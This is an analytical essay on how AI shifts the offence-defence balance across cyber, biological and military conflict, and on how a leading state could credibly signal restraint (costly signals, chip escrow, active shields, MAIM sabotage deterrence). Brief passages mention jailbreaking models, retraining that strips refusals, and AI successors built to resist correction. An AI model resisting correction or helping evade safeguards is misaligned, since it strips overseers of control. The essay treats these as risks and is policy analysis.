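AI could help the defender if both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap in the flaws each side finds favours the defender. In a newer model, from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), AI can instead hurt the defender, because attackers can use it to wear down AI-based defences. Each addition to those defences therefore also gives attackers more to gain from investing, and a defender that starts with an advantage can lose it as its own spending grows.

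Many organisations will not spend enough on defence to show which model is right. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only those who invest in defence. Leading technology companies usually do, but a restrained developer also relies on suppliers and customers that may not.

### The trouble with a single balance

An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that it is a mistake to talk about "the" offence-defence balance, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom and for what. For example, seizing half of a country may cost an attacker three times what the defence costs, while seizing all of it may cost no more than the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe partly agree, and prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

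The essay also describes two rivals, here called A and B. Attacking B costs A three times what it costs B to defend, but attacking A costs B only a sixth of what it costs A to defend. The product of these ratios is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, and because it is below 1, both countries would do better to attack than to defend. If A fortifies itself until attacking it costs as much as defending it, the product rises to 3 and both countries prefer defence. A has then become safer without any new means of attack, as a restrained state would hope to do.

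*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because in the middle range states need large arsenals to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are big. A state that improves its defences from very weak to mediocre could therefore end up worse off.

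This complicates the advice in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, which argues that there is little use in asking which side the balance favours, since the goal either way is to push it towards defence. That advice is sound if the push goes far enough. The three times in *The Polarity Problem* avoid some of the confusion because they describe one attacker, one defender and one kind of attack.

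### What AI changes in cyber conflict

Cyber conflict is the best-measured case. Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. It can monitor a whole network around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack spreads. Defenders can also share data on threats, as they would in the proposed networks of distributed defence, while attackers usually have to work in secret.

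He describes three ways this could change. The first is cost. The most capable AI systems increasingly need a lot of computing power each time they run. If a thorough search of one program costs $20,000, a company that depends on 1,000 programs would have to pay $20 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just one. The price of a given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but an attacker with money can always use the newest and most expensive systems on a few targets. Defenders can reduce the disadvantage by sharing the cost of checking software they all use.

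AI could also automate an entire attack. Sophisticated operations have often required months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, which Withers gives as one reason why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Automated attacks would take less time, and people might not be able to respond quickly enough. A defender could use an active shield, an automated defence that acts only in response to an attack, but an attacker might trick it into locking out the people it is meant to protect.

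Withers's third concern is reliability. An attacker can run an unreliable system many times and needs only one success, while a failure in a defender's system may shut down the defender's own business. Withers gives these dangers more space than the benefits because they would be so disruptive, not because he finds the evidence for them stronger.

In September 2025, he still considered a fully autonomous hacker speculative. OpenAI's newest models had solved one of the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, but needed substantial help with the others. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges from start to finish. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, designed them to simulate attacks with many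 steps.

The two sets of tests differ, so they do not give a rate of progress. Performance in a simulation can also exceed performance against a real organisation. Even so, attack time probably depends less on the supply of skilled people now than it did when Withers wrote.

### How much attack skill a defender needs

Defence and attack overlap in more than the search for flaws, because the surest way to learn whether a suspected flaw is dangerous is to try to exploit it.

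Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. For one of them, the encryption library wolfSSL, the model built a working exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that severe. A defender that couldn't make such checks would spend much of its repair time on the wrong flaws.

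Testing without attack skills can also miss dangers that appear only when an attacker combines several steps, such as using a minor flaw to enter a network and a stolen password to move through it. And it can underestimate what an AI model can do. Withers cites Google researchers who gave language models standard coding tools and let them correct their own mistakes, which improved their scores on a test of finding flaws by a factor of 20. A developer that never seriously tries to make its model attack anything may not realise what a rival could do with a similar one.

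Defenders can do without much of an offensive cyber capability. They do not need to study foreign targets, break into them in advance or keep secret access for years. They can practise attacks on copies of their own systems, and hire outside firms or ask a government institute to test those systems. A restrained developer can therefore give up operations against others and still learn how attacks work. This may do little to reassure a nervous rival, since people who know how attacks work could use that knowledge against it.

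The American armed forces have taken the opposite view. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has followed a doctrine of "persistent engagement", under which its operators stay inside adversaries' networks and disrupt attacks before they begin. On this view, a state that waits in its own networks gives up early warning and the chance to act first. Withers accepts that intrusions can have defensive value, because they reveal what other countries can and are willing to do. He also notes that an intrusion's intent is hard to judge, so the other side may mistake a defensive one for the start of an attack.

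Defenders can get some warning without breaking into an attacker's systems. After attackers compromised software made by SolarWinds, defenders worked out the extent of the breach largely by identifying and then redirecting the attackers' communications. AI may weaken this method, since an autonomous attack would have less need to communicate with anyone.

A restrained state should also expect its rivals to keep some flaws secret. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* uses two game-theoretic models in which countries either report flaws to software makers or save them for attacks. In both, at least one country has a reason to choose attack, so mutual defence is not stable. A country that reports flaws also makes its rivals' computers safer if they use the same software, but its rivals may not report the flaws they find.

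### Early access for defenders

AI developers can shift the balance toward defence by letting defenders use a powerful model first. This is partial restraint, because the developer builds the dangerous capability but limits who can use it. Withers suggested something similar in 2025, giving priority to the most important software.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving its model Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The company said in May that it was not releasing the model to the public because no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June it announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

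OpenAI runs a parallel programme called Daybreak. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that OpenAI split the programme into two tiers in August 2026, one for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking repairs, and the other for authorised research into flaws and ways to exploit them. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

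These programmes shorten the lag only for the organisations they admit. A restrained developer outside them may get the same tools no sooner than its attackers do. It also has to trust the company that decides who gets in, which may be a competitor.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Early access has produced far more discoveries than repairs. In the first month, the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. In open-source projects, Anthropic's model flagged 6,202 more that it estimated to be that serious. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

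According to a broader count given by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects by the same date, and 97 of them (about 6%) were confirmed as fixed.

Both figures probably make the problem look worse than it was. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. They also make some repairs without announcing them. Anthropic still concedes that the low number reflects a real difficulty. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check whether it has already been fixed and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design a fix. Many maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but the remaining ones will probably take longer if that average covers only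 completed repairs.

Companies fix flaws faster in code they own. While testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Users of a security tool based on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because businesses were working on their own programs. A restrained developer may therefore be able to protect the software it writes fairly quickly but still depend on overworked volunteers to fix the other software it uses.

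*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) shifts attention from who finds a flaw first to how many flaws defenders can fix in a given time. In the terms of *The Polarity Problem*, AI has shortened the first part of the defence time but left much of the rest unchanged.

Users who have not yet installed a published update remain exposed, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then exploit it. This used to take days or weeks, but Withers reports that the time has been falling. Installing every update immediately is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread disruption.

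### How long the head start lasts

Early access gives defenders a lead only until attackers get a similar model. One likely candidate is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

Here the attacker lags, a case that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also cover. In their model, the attack succeeds if lag + attack time < defence time. Suppose defenders need six months to find, repair and update their software, and an attacker needs one month once it has a good enough model. If the lag is four months, the attack comes after five months and defenders are exposed for one month. If the lag is seven months, defenders finish two months before the attack. The institute's range therefore includes lags at which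 the attack would succeed and lags at which it would fail. The usual 90-day period before disclosure could alone use up three of the months.

The estimate applies mainly to criminals and small groups that depend on public models. An unrestrained rival that can train its own models does not have to wait for a public release, and it may be keeping its best model secret. It could also steal a closed model. Withers expects more attempted thefts as models become more useful for attack, and he notes that Anthropic has admitted it could not yet protect its systems from the most advanced state attackers. Defenders could have no head start against such a rival, or the rival could be ahead of them.

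An average lag can also hide differences in which flaws each model finds. Withers asks whether the strongest AI systems find every flaw that weaker ones find, which is not true of human experts. If so, a defender with the best model can close every hole that a weaker model would reveal. Otherwise, an attacker with an older model might find a flaw that the defender's model missed, however large the measured lag. Withers leaves the question open and urges researchers to test it.

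### Biology and physical weapons

Biology may be harder to defend than software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that some AI capabilities may favour attackers even when defenders have the better model. Its example is a very capable protein-prediction system that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. A lead of several months would then protect defenders much less than it does in software. The paper adds that a lead may disappear as AI approaches the limit of what it can do in a field, because everyone eventually reaches the same level.

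Defence time is also much longer for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. Software makers can send a repair to every user at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and delivery. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Even with no lag, a defender that needed eleven months would be exposed to any attack that took less time to prepare. Governments can shorten the wait by stockpiling treatments or developing vaccines for likely threats in advance, but this works less well against an unexpected agent.

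There is less evidence for these claims than for those about cyber. Researchers can let an AI system attack a simulated network and count the flaws it finds, but they cannot safely release a pathogen to see how a population copes. Creating a dangerous biological agent to test a cure is also a risk. A defender who gives up offensive biology therefore loses some knowledge but also removes a possible source of accidents.

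Better protection against one kind of attack can make another kind more likely. In another of The Course Correct's invented cases, a country has biological weapons but does not use them because the disease might spread back to its own people. A neighbour then seals its borders against invasion. The sealed borders would also keep an outbreak inside the neighbour's territory, so the country with the weapons has less reason to hold back.

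Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for conventional forces as for software. In their model, a border has ten points, and each side can place at most one unit of troops at each point. The defender spreads its army evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates its army, but needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each army has one unit, 0.8 of the attacker's unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through, and with five each, none get through.

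AI and robotics could allow states to field many more weapons, and a restrained state might benefit once it had enough to defend every point. Until then, growth in both sides' arsenals would favour the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may follow this pattern but that missile defence probably does not. These results come from simplified models, and a state relying on them would have to build its defences years before it could know whether those defences worked.

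## Making restraint believable

A rival that does not believe a restrained developer's promises may launch a preventive attack if the developer seems likely to gain the power to dominate. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that build things molecule by molecule, describes this danger in the Cold War. Drexler expected the Soviet leadership to learn of any secret Western breakthrough, fear a decisive weapon and perhaps attack "while they still could".

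Patell and Guest study the same danger in the case of the United States and AI. In the hardest case they consider, everyone is sure that the United States will be the first to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In their view, reassuring other countries is in the United States' own interest, because a war with a near-equal would do great damage even to the winner. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for a stable standoff, giving up some capacity to win a nuclear war.

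Most of Patell and Guest's proposals are for the government, although companies build the most advanced systems. Rivals may not distinguish between the government and these companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers, when discussing Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### The power shift and the type shift

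A promise the leader makes today has to hold when it is much stronger. A financial penalty that would hurt a country now may seem trivial once AI has multiplied its wealth. A state's good behaviour while others can still punish it is also weak evidence of how it will behave later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

The type shift problem is that what leaders want can change. In game theory, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, in this case how much it wants to dominate others. Standard signalling models keep the type fixed, but governments change and so do the people in them. A rival may also suspect that as domination becomes easier, leaders will want it more, and no official has ever held enough power to prove otherwise.

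Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival would accept. Suppose a preventive war would cost the rival c, being dominated would cost it V, and the chance that a peaceful leader turns aggressive is p. Waiting then costs the rival p × V on average, so it holds off only if

p ≤ c/V.

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it accepts up to a 20% risk of domination to avoid war. (All numbers in this section are illustrations.) If a peaceful leadership has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk passes 20% in the fifth year.

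### Four kinds of costly signal

A state that planned to dominate others would promise not to, just as a peaceful one would. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that show intent because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by taking them. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts signals by when the state bears the loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later.

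Suppose an aggressive leader values domination at 100 and restraint at 60. The table shows how each kind of signal changes its choice.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Payoff from dominating | Payoff from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 100 | 60 |
| Sunk cost of 20 | Now, whatever it does later | 80 | 40 |
| Installment cost of 20 | Later, whatever it does | 80 | 40 |
| Tying hands, with a penalty of 50 | Later, only if it dominates | 50 | 60 |
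| Reducible cost of 50 | Now, with a refund if it holds back | 50 | 60 |

**Sunk costs** fail because they reduce both payoffs equally, so domination is still worth 40 more than restraint. They can work in an ordinary crisis, where a state that mobilises its troops shows that it cares enough about the outcome to bear the expense. But here the aggressive state has more reason to bear a loss than the peaceful one. Suppose a preventive attack would leave either state with nothing. Avoiding the attack is then worth 60 to a state that would hold back and 100 to one that would go on to dominate, so the aggressive state would accept any loss the peaceful one would.

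**Installment costs** are paid later but have the same weakness. In Quek's example of a nuclear base in an ally's country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. The spending may still help a little, because voters may be angrier with a leader who pays for restraint and then abandons it than with one who only breaks a promise.

**Tying hands** means arranging a penalty that the leader incurs only if it breaks its word. In the table, any penalty above 40 makes restraint the better choice. The rival doesn't learn whether the leader is peaceful, but it doesn't need to, because both types of leader hold back.

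It is hard to find a large enough penalty. If AI raised the value of domination to 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 940. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seems to gain from it. Other states normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a dominant state might no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, since ruling as a tyrant may be less attractive than outgrowing one's rivals, but they doubt it would be enough alone.

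They also say that tied hands can fail through a type shift, in which an aggressive leader replaces a peaceful one, but their own model suggests that this depends on the size of the penalty. A penalty larger than the gain from domination would restrain the aggressive leader too. It would fail only if the new leader valued domination more highly than was expected when the penalty was set.

**Reducible costs** are deposits that the leader can earn back. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce its losses if it fights, so building them shows that it is willing to go to war. Patell and Guest reverse this by refunding a state that holds back. Their version does not rely on voters or foreign opinion, but the deposit still has to outweigh the gain from domination. In their model, the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, a risk it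 does not run with tied hands.

The last two signals can reveal the leader's type in one special case. An aggressive leader will refuse to commit itself if it would rather fight a war now than hold back and risk the rival catching up, and if the penalty would also make domination worse for it than war. The rival can then infer from the refusal that the leader is aggressive.

### Measures a government could take now

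Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures might together be convincing. Regular diplomacy would renew assurances as leaders change, and would help the United States find out whether other countries believe them. The United States could also appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave. They could do this without waiting for their government, though training does not always make a system follow its specification.

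Congress could also make it harder for a president to start a war alone. Presidents have ordered strikes without its approval, including in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, and government lawyers argued that these operations fell outside the limits on war. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end sooner, so this definition might not cover the kind of attack that worries a rival.

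Secret operations are even harder to supervise. The president can limit reports on a covert action to eight congressional leaders, and can extend that limit after 180 days. The Pentagon can tell only a few people on each relevant congressional committee about its most sensitive weapons programmes. Patell and Guest suggest ending that exception for weapons derived from AI. They acknowledge that special rules for such weapons might make rivals think the weapons are close, but they expect the rules to reassure rivals more than alarm them.

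### Making domination impossible

A leading state could try to remove its own option to dominate rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or systems that have them but refuse to use them even when their operators ask. If rivals were certain that the guarantee worked, they would not need to know how much the state wanted to dominate or who would govern it in ten years.

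No developer can reliably control AI systems in this way yet. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Leaving capabilities out is also difficult, because dangerous skills may appear as a by-product of general ability, and the developer would have to find and remove them.

Even a developer that succeeded in limiting its systems would have trouble proving it. Its rivals would need to know that the systems they can inspect are limited and that it has no others. Ruling out a hidden system could require monitoring large amounts of compute across the country. An inspection's findings can also go out of date, because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests.

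People could also get around the guarantee through dual-use inventions. An AI system might refuse to design weapons but help invent a new material or manufacturing process that people then use to make them. To prevent this, a restrained developer would have to block a great deal of useful research, and it would lose the benefits of that research even if its rivals never noticed the sacrifice.

The guarantee also has to cover successor systems, because a limited AI could help build an unlimited one. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system helps build only successors that follow the same rule. The rule would be very hard to implement and could be dangerous if it worked. Researchers generally want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but this rule would probably require systems that resist such correction. Someone could also use the method to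 make harmful principles permanent.

Mechanisms built into chips might enforce some of these limits, though the technology could take several years to develop. For now, a partial guarantee is closer to tying hands, because it makes domination slower and harder without ruling it out.

### Chips held in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. The deposit is a reducible cost, and in principle it can be as large as necessary.

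If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely to train and run its systems. Because it could use the chips throughout, they could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the third party could hold the deposit until several years after the leader reaches a certain level of AI, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

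Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. An amount that is politically acceptable today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI, which might make more chips. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

A leader strong enough to dominate its rival might also take the deposit back by force. If it thinks it has a 40% chance of recovering a deposit worth 50, its expected loss is 30, which is less than the 40 it gains from domination in the earlier example. The host could lower that chance by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the leader would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. But this gives the host considerable power over the leader. The host might threaten the chips in an unrelated dispute, or the rival might pressure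 the host into seizing them.

### Active shields

Drexler came up with the idea of active shields, which act only in response to an attack. He first used the term for tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous self-replicating ones, much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He then applied it to missile defence. An ordinary orbital system that can shoot down missiles could probably also destroy an opponent's defences or stop the opponent from building any.

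Drexler's solution was to build the limit into the machine. It would fire only if its sensors and computers detected what looked like a massive first strike. A system that responded only to huge flights of missiles would be no use for attacking or for blockading space. It would not distinguish between the two sides' missiles, and no general would command it from day to day. Drexler compared it to a sea or mountain range that protects the countries on both sides. Other nations could inspect the designs, components and production steps, which he thought could show them what the system would do without teaching them how to make all of its parts.

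Patell and Guest set demanding conditions for such a weapon to reassure anyone. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove its limits or secretly build unlimited replacements. Shields would also have to make up a large share of the arsenal, because otherwise the leader could attack with its other weapons.

The sensors could also be fooled. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, or an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would have reason to argue for conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

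Simpler limits are harder to fool. A missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace only has to detect its location, not determine who started the war. But it also could not retaliate against that rival's territory, so its owner would lose a deterrent as well as a means of attack. Locking weapons has some precedent, since nuclear states fit their warheads with devices that prevent unauthorised use. But these devices stop individuals from firing the weapons without restraining the military as a whole.

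An imperfect shield could still be useful. If a defensive strike would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail, the owner would have less reason to attack and its rival would have less to fear.

### Objections to active shields

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the 1990s, makes arguments that apply to active shields, though it does not mention them by name. One is that a force that waits to be attacked may not survive to respond. Gubrud imagines two sides with huge numbers of small weapons mixed together in the oceans or in orbit. The attacker sends its order in advance and strikes everywhere at once. Even if the defender's weapons are programmed to counterattack automatically, they still have to detect the attack and pass on the warning. A warning takes at least a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres, while a laser beam from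 three kilometres away arrives in a hundredth of that time.

This argument is strongest where opposing weapons are close together. Gubrud expects more time to respond at national borders, though still very little. A shield around its owner's territory would therefore be less exposed than one in shared space, where Drexler placed his example.

Gubrud also argues that defences can undermine deterrence. If a country combined shelters for its population with missile defences and weapons that could disarm an opponent, victory in a nuclear war might start to look possible. Its rivals would then have a strong reason to arm. Drexler's system avoids this problem if it protects both sides equally. A restrained developer without offensive weapons would also cause less alarm, because a shield is most threatening when its owner can attack from behind it.

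More recently, the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposed shields that many parties run together while watching one another. It acknowledges that it has no simple answer to what happens if one side is ready first, since the others might attack before that side can switch on its shield. It also raises the question of how an automated system can trust its sensors when hostile parties may control some of them.

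The Foresight Institute also fears that a shield could amount to a permanent military takeover. A government able to build a shield with strict limits could build the same shield without them. The institute gives the example of ThinThread, a surveillance prototype at the US National Security Agency. The prototype would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause linking them to a serious crime. The agency cancelled the project, and the system that eventually replaced it lacked this protection.

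### Automatic degradation

Automatic degradation damages the leader's own assets as a penalty for attacking first. Patell and Guest give the simple example of a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. A milder version would temporarily lock the assets.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a similar rule. Any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. It is unclear whether an AI agreement should also have a way to stop the punishment. A dominant state might use it to escape the penalty, but without it a false alarm could cripple an innocent country.

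To fool this system, an enemy has to fake an attack by the leader, whereas to defeat an active shield it has to hide a real attack. Forging a properly authenticated message may be harder than jamming one, but with radar or seismic sensors, creating a false signal may be easier than hiding a real event.

The leader could also build new weapons or AI systems without the switch. Doing so would take time and money, and the agreement could treat it as a violation that triggers the penalty. Enforcing this would again require someone to detect the new systems.

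Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic degradation today, and they are not sure it should. They offer these measures for a future in which the danger of preventive war is much greater.

### When the rival is unsure

The prospects improve if the rival is uncertain about the threat. Patell and Guest point out that it may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain one, and whether the United States would use that advantage to dominate others. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the restraint only has to last until then. Their argument here is informal, because their formal models assume that the leader will gain the advantage.

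As a rough test, suppose the rival thinks each of the three events has a 50% chance of happening, given the ones before it. The overall risk of domination is then 12.5%, below the earlier threshold of 20% at which it would attack. If the rival were certain that the first two would happen, the risk would be 50%, and the leader would have to do much more to reassure it.

Showing restraint helps less as the technology improves. If the first two chances rise to 90% each, the leader has to convince its rival that the chance of aggression is below about 25%. Restraint is therefore easiest to demonstrate early, when a preventive attack is least likely. But early measures can backfire by suggesting that the leader expects a breakthrough. Suppose a new policy lowers the chance of aggression from 50% to 30% but raises the first two chances from 50% to 70% each. The overall risk then rises from 12.5%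 to 14.7%.

The threshold also depends on how much the rival would lose by attacking. If half of that loss of 20 came from expected retaliation, a developer that gave up the means to retaliate would lower the threshold to 10%, and the original risk of 12.5% would be enough to provoke an attack. The developer would have to make its rival less suspicious to be as safe as before. A rival that regarded domination as ten times worse than in the example would attack at a risk of only 2%.

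Doubt may also prevent a war without preventing an arms race. Gubrud thought no country was likely to gain a large enough lead to disarm all the others, but he still considered fear of such a lead the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. Patell and Guest also warn that frightened governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States, though this is not the focus of their paper.

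## Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

A state that restrains its AI development may reassure its rival but still fear that the rival will race ahead. It could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project if the rival comes too close to dominance. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which mutual threats would slow every side without a treaty. But such threats require offensive capability, which a restrained actor has at least partly given up.

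### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial convinces an opponent that an attack would fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that even a successful attack would do it more harm than good. A bank vault deters thieves by denial, and the threat of prison deters them by punishment. Karl Mueller applies this distinction to attacks on AI projects in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) published by the RAND Corporation.

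As a rough formula, an attack on an AI project is worthwhile if

p × G > C + a × R.

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and G is the attacker's gain from success compared with leaving the project alone. C is the cost of mounting the attack, a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and R is the harm from retaliation. Defences lower p, and threats of punishment raise a × R. Reassurance lowers G, because a rival that trusts the leader has less to gain from attacking it.

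Mueller points out that denial works poorly against attacks that cost almost nothing. Suppose success is worth 100 and a cyberattack costs 1. (The numbers in this section are illustrations, not estimates.) The attack is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 1%. If retaliation would do 50 in damage to the attacker and the victim has a 10% chance of identifying it, the threshold rises to 6%. If the chance of identification is 80%, the threshold is 41%. Being able to trace attacks therefore matters as much as being able to punish them, and it threatens nobody.

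### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed MAIM, a regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone. A rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the system could threaten every country. Other states would therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they trusted its engineers.

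These states could escalate in stages. They would start with espionage, to learn what the rival was building, and then move to covert sabotage that made the project fail without an obvious cause. If that was not enough, they could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes on the same targets, and after that a wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep the arrangement stable. States would make clear in advance how they might escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections would help states distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary uses of AI.

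The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues see MAIM as a supplement to MAD. MAD threatens an attacker's cities, whereas MAIM at first threatens only a rival's AI project. It is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, but it denies success by attacking the project.

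A threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a rival. Suppose a state must spend 10 on a project that would be worth 100 if it succeeded and nothing if saboteurs stopped it. The state will race unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 90%. The table shows how this threshold changes if the prize is bigger or if the sabotage also sets off a wider conflict.

| Value of success | Extra loss from a wider conflict | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
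|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Even a capable saboteur might have less than a 90% chance of success. It has to see the project in time, recognise it as a bid for dominance, get through its defences and do lasting damage. If each step has a 90% chance of working, given that the earlier ones did, the overall chance is about 66%. In the table, that is enough to deter the racing state only if its losses from a wider conflict would equal at least half the value of what it hoped to win. Much of the deterrence comes from the fear of escalation, so measures that make escalation less likely can also weaken the threat.

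### Seeing the project in time

Barnett and Scher discuss a similar scenario, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They say that states must consistently detect and sabotage a project before its owner can turn it into a decisive advantage. Suppose a project would reach such an advantage six months after its first clear signs. A rival that takes four months to be sure of what it is seeing, and then three months to prepare its sabotage, will be a month too late.

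The rival could save time by gaining access to the project's systems before any crisis, but this carries the usual risk that the owner would mistake the intrusion for an attack.

In another of the RAND essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their work. They also warn that governments could hide military projects behind this commercial activity. A government that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to hide its most advanced work.

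Even a visible project may be hard to assess. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states cannot count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, and that current methods of measuring it are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore study the same project and disagree about how dangerous it is.

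### Agreeing on what triggers an attack

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the question of red lines. A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line because it is unmistakable and both sides know what it would provoke. AI development has no such moment, because a company trains a somewhat better model, uses it to speed up its research, and then trains another.

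In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related proposal for an international moratorium on advanced AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, identifies the assumption behind that idea, which is that states can detect and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that interrupting it there would prevent the development of smarter-than-human systems. Members of Yudkowsky's moratorium could write that limit into their agreement, but states relying on MAIM might each have their own limit in mind.

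Announcing the limit would help, but it would also let a rival safely go right up to it. Mueller notes that vaguer threats may keep an opponent further away, and that leaders dislike rigid commitments. He adds that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay is in the same collection, suggests tying threats to well-defined safety standards. A state that broke an agreed standard would then know why others were threatening it. The lack of a standard might be part of what leads to a surprise strike.

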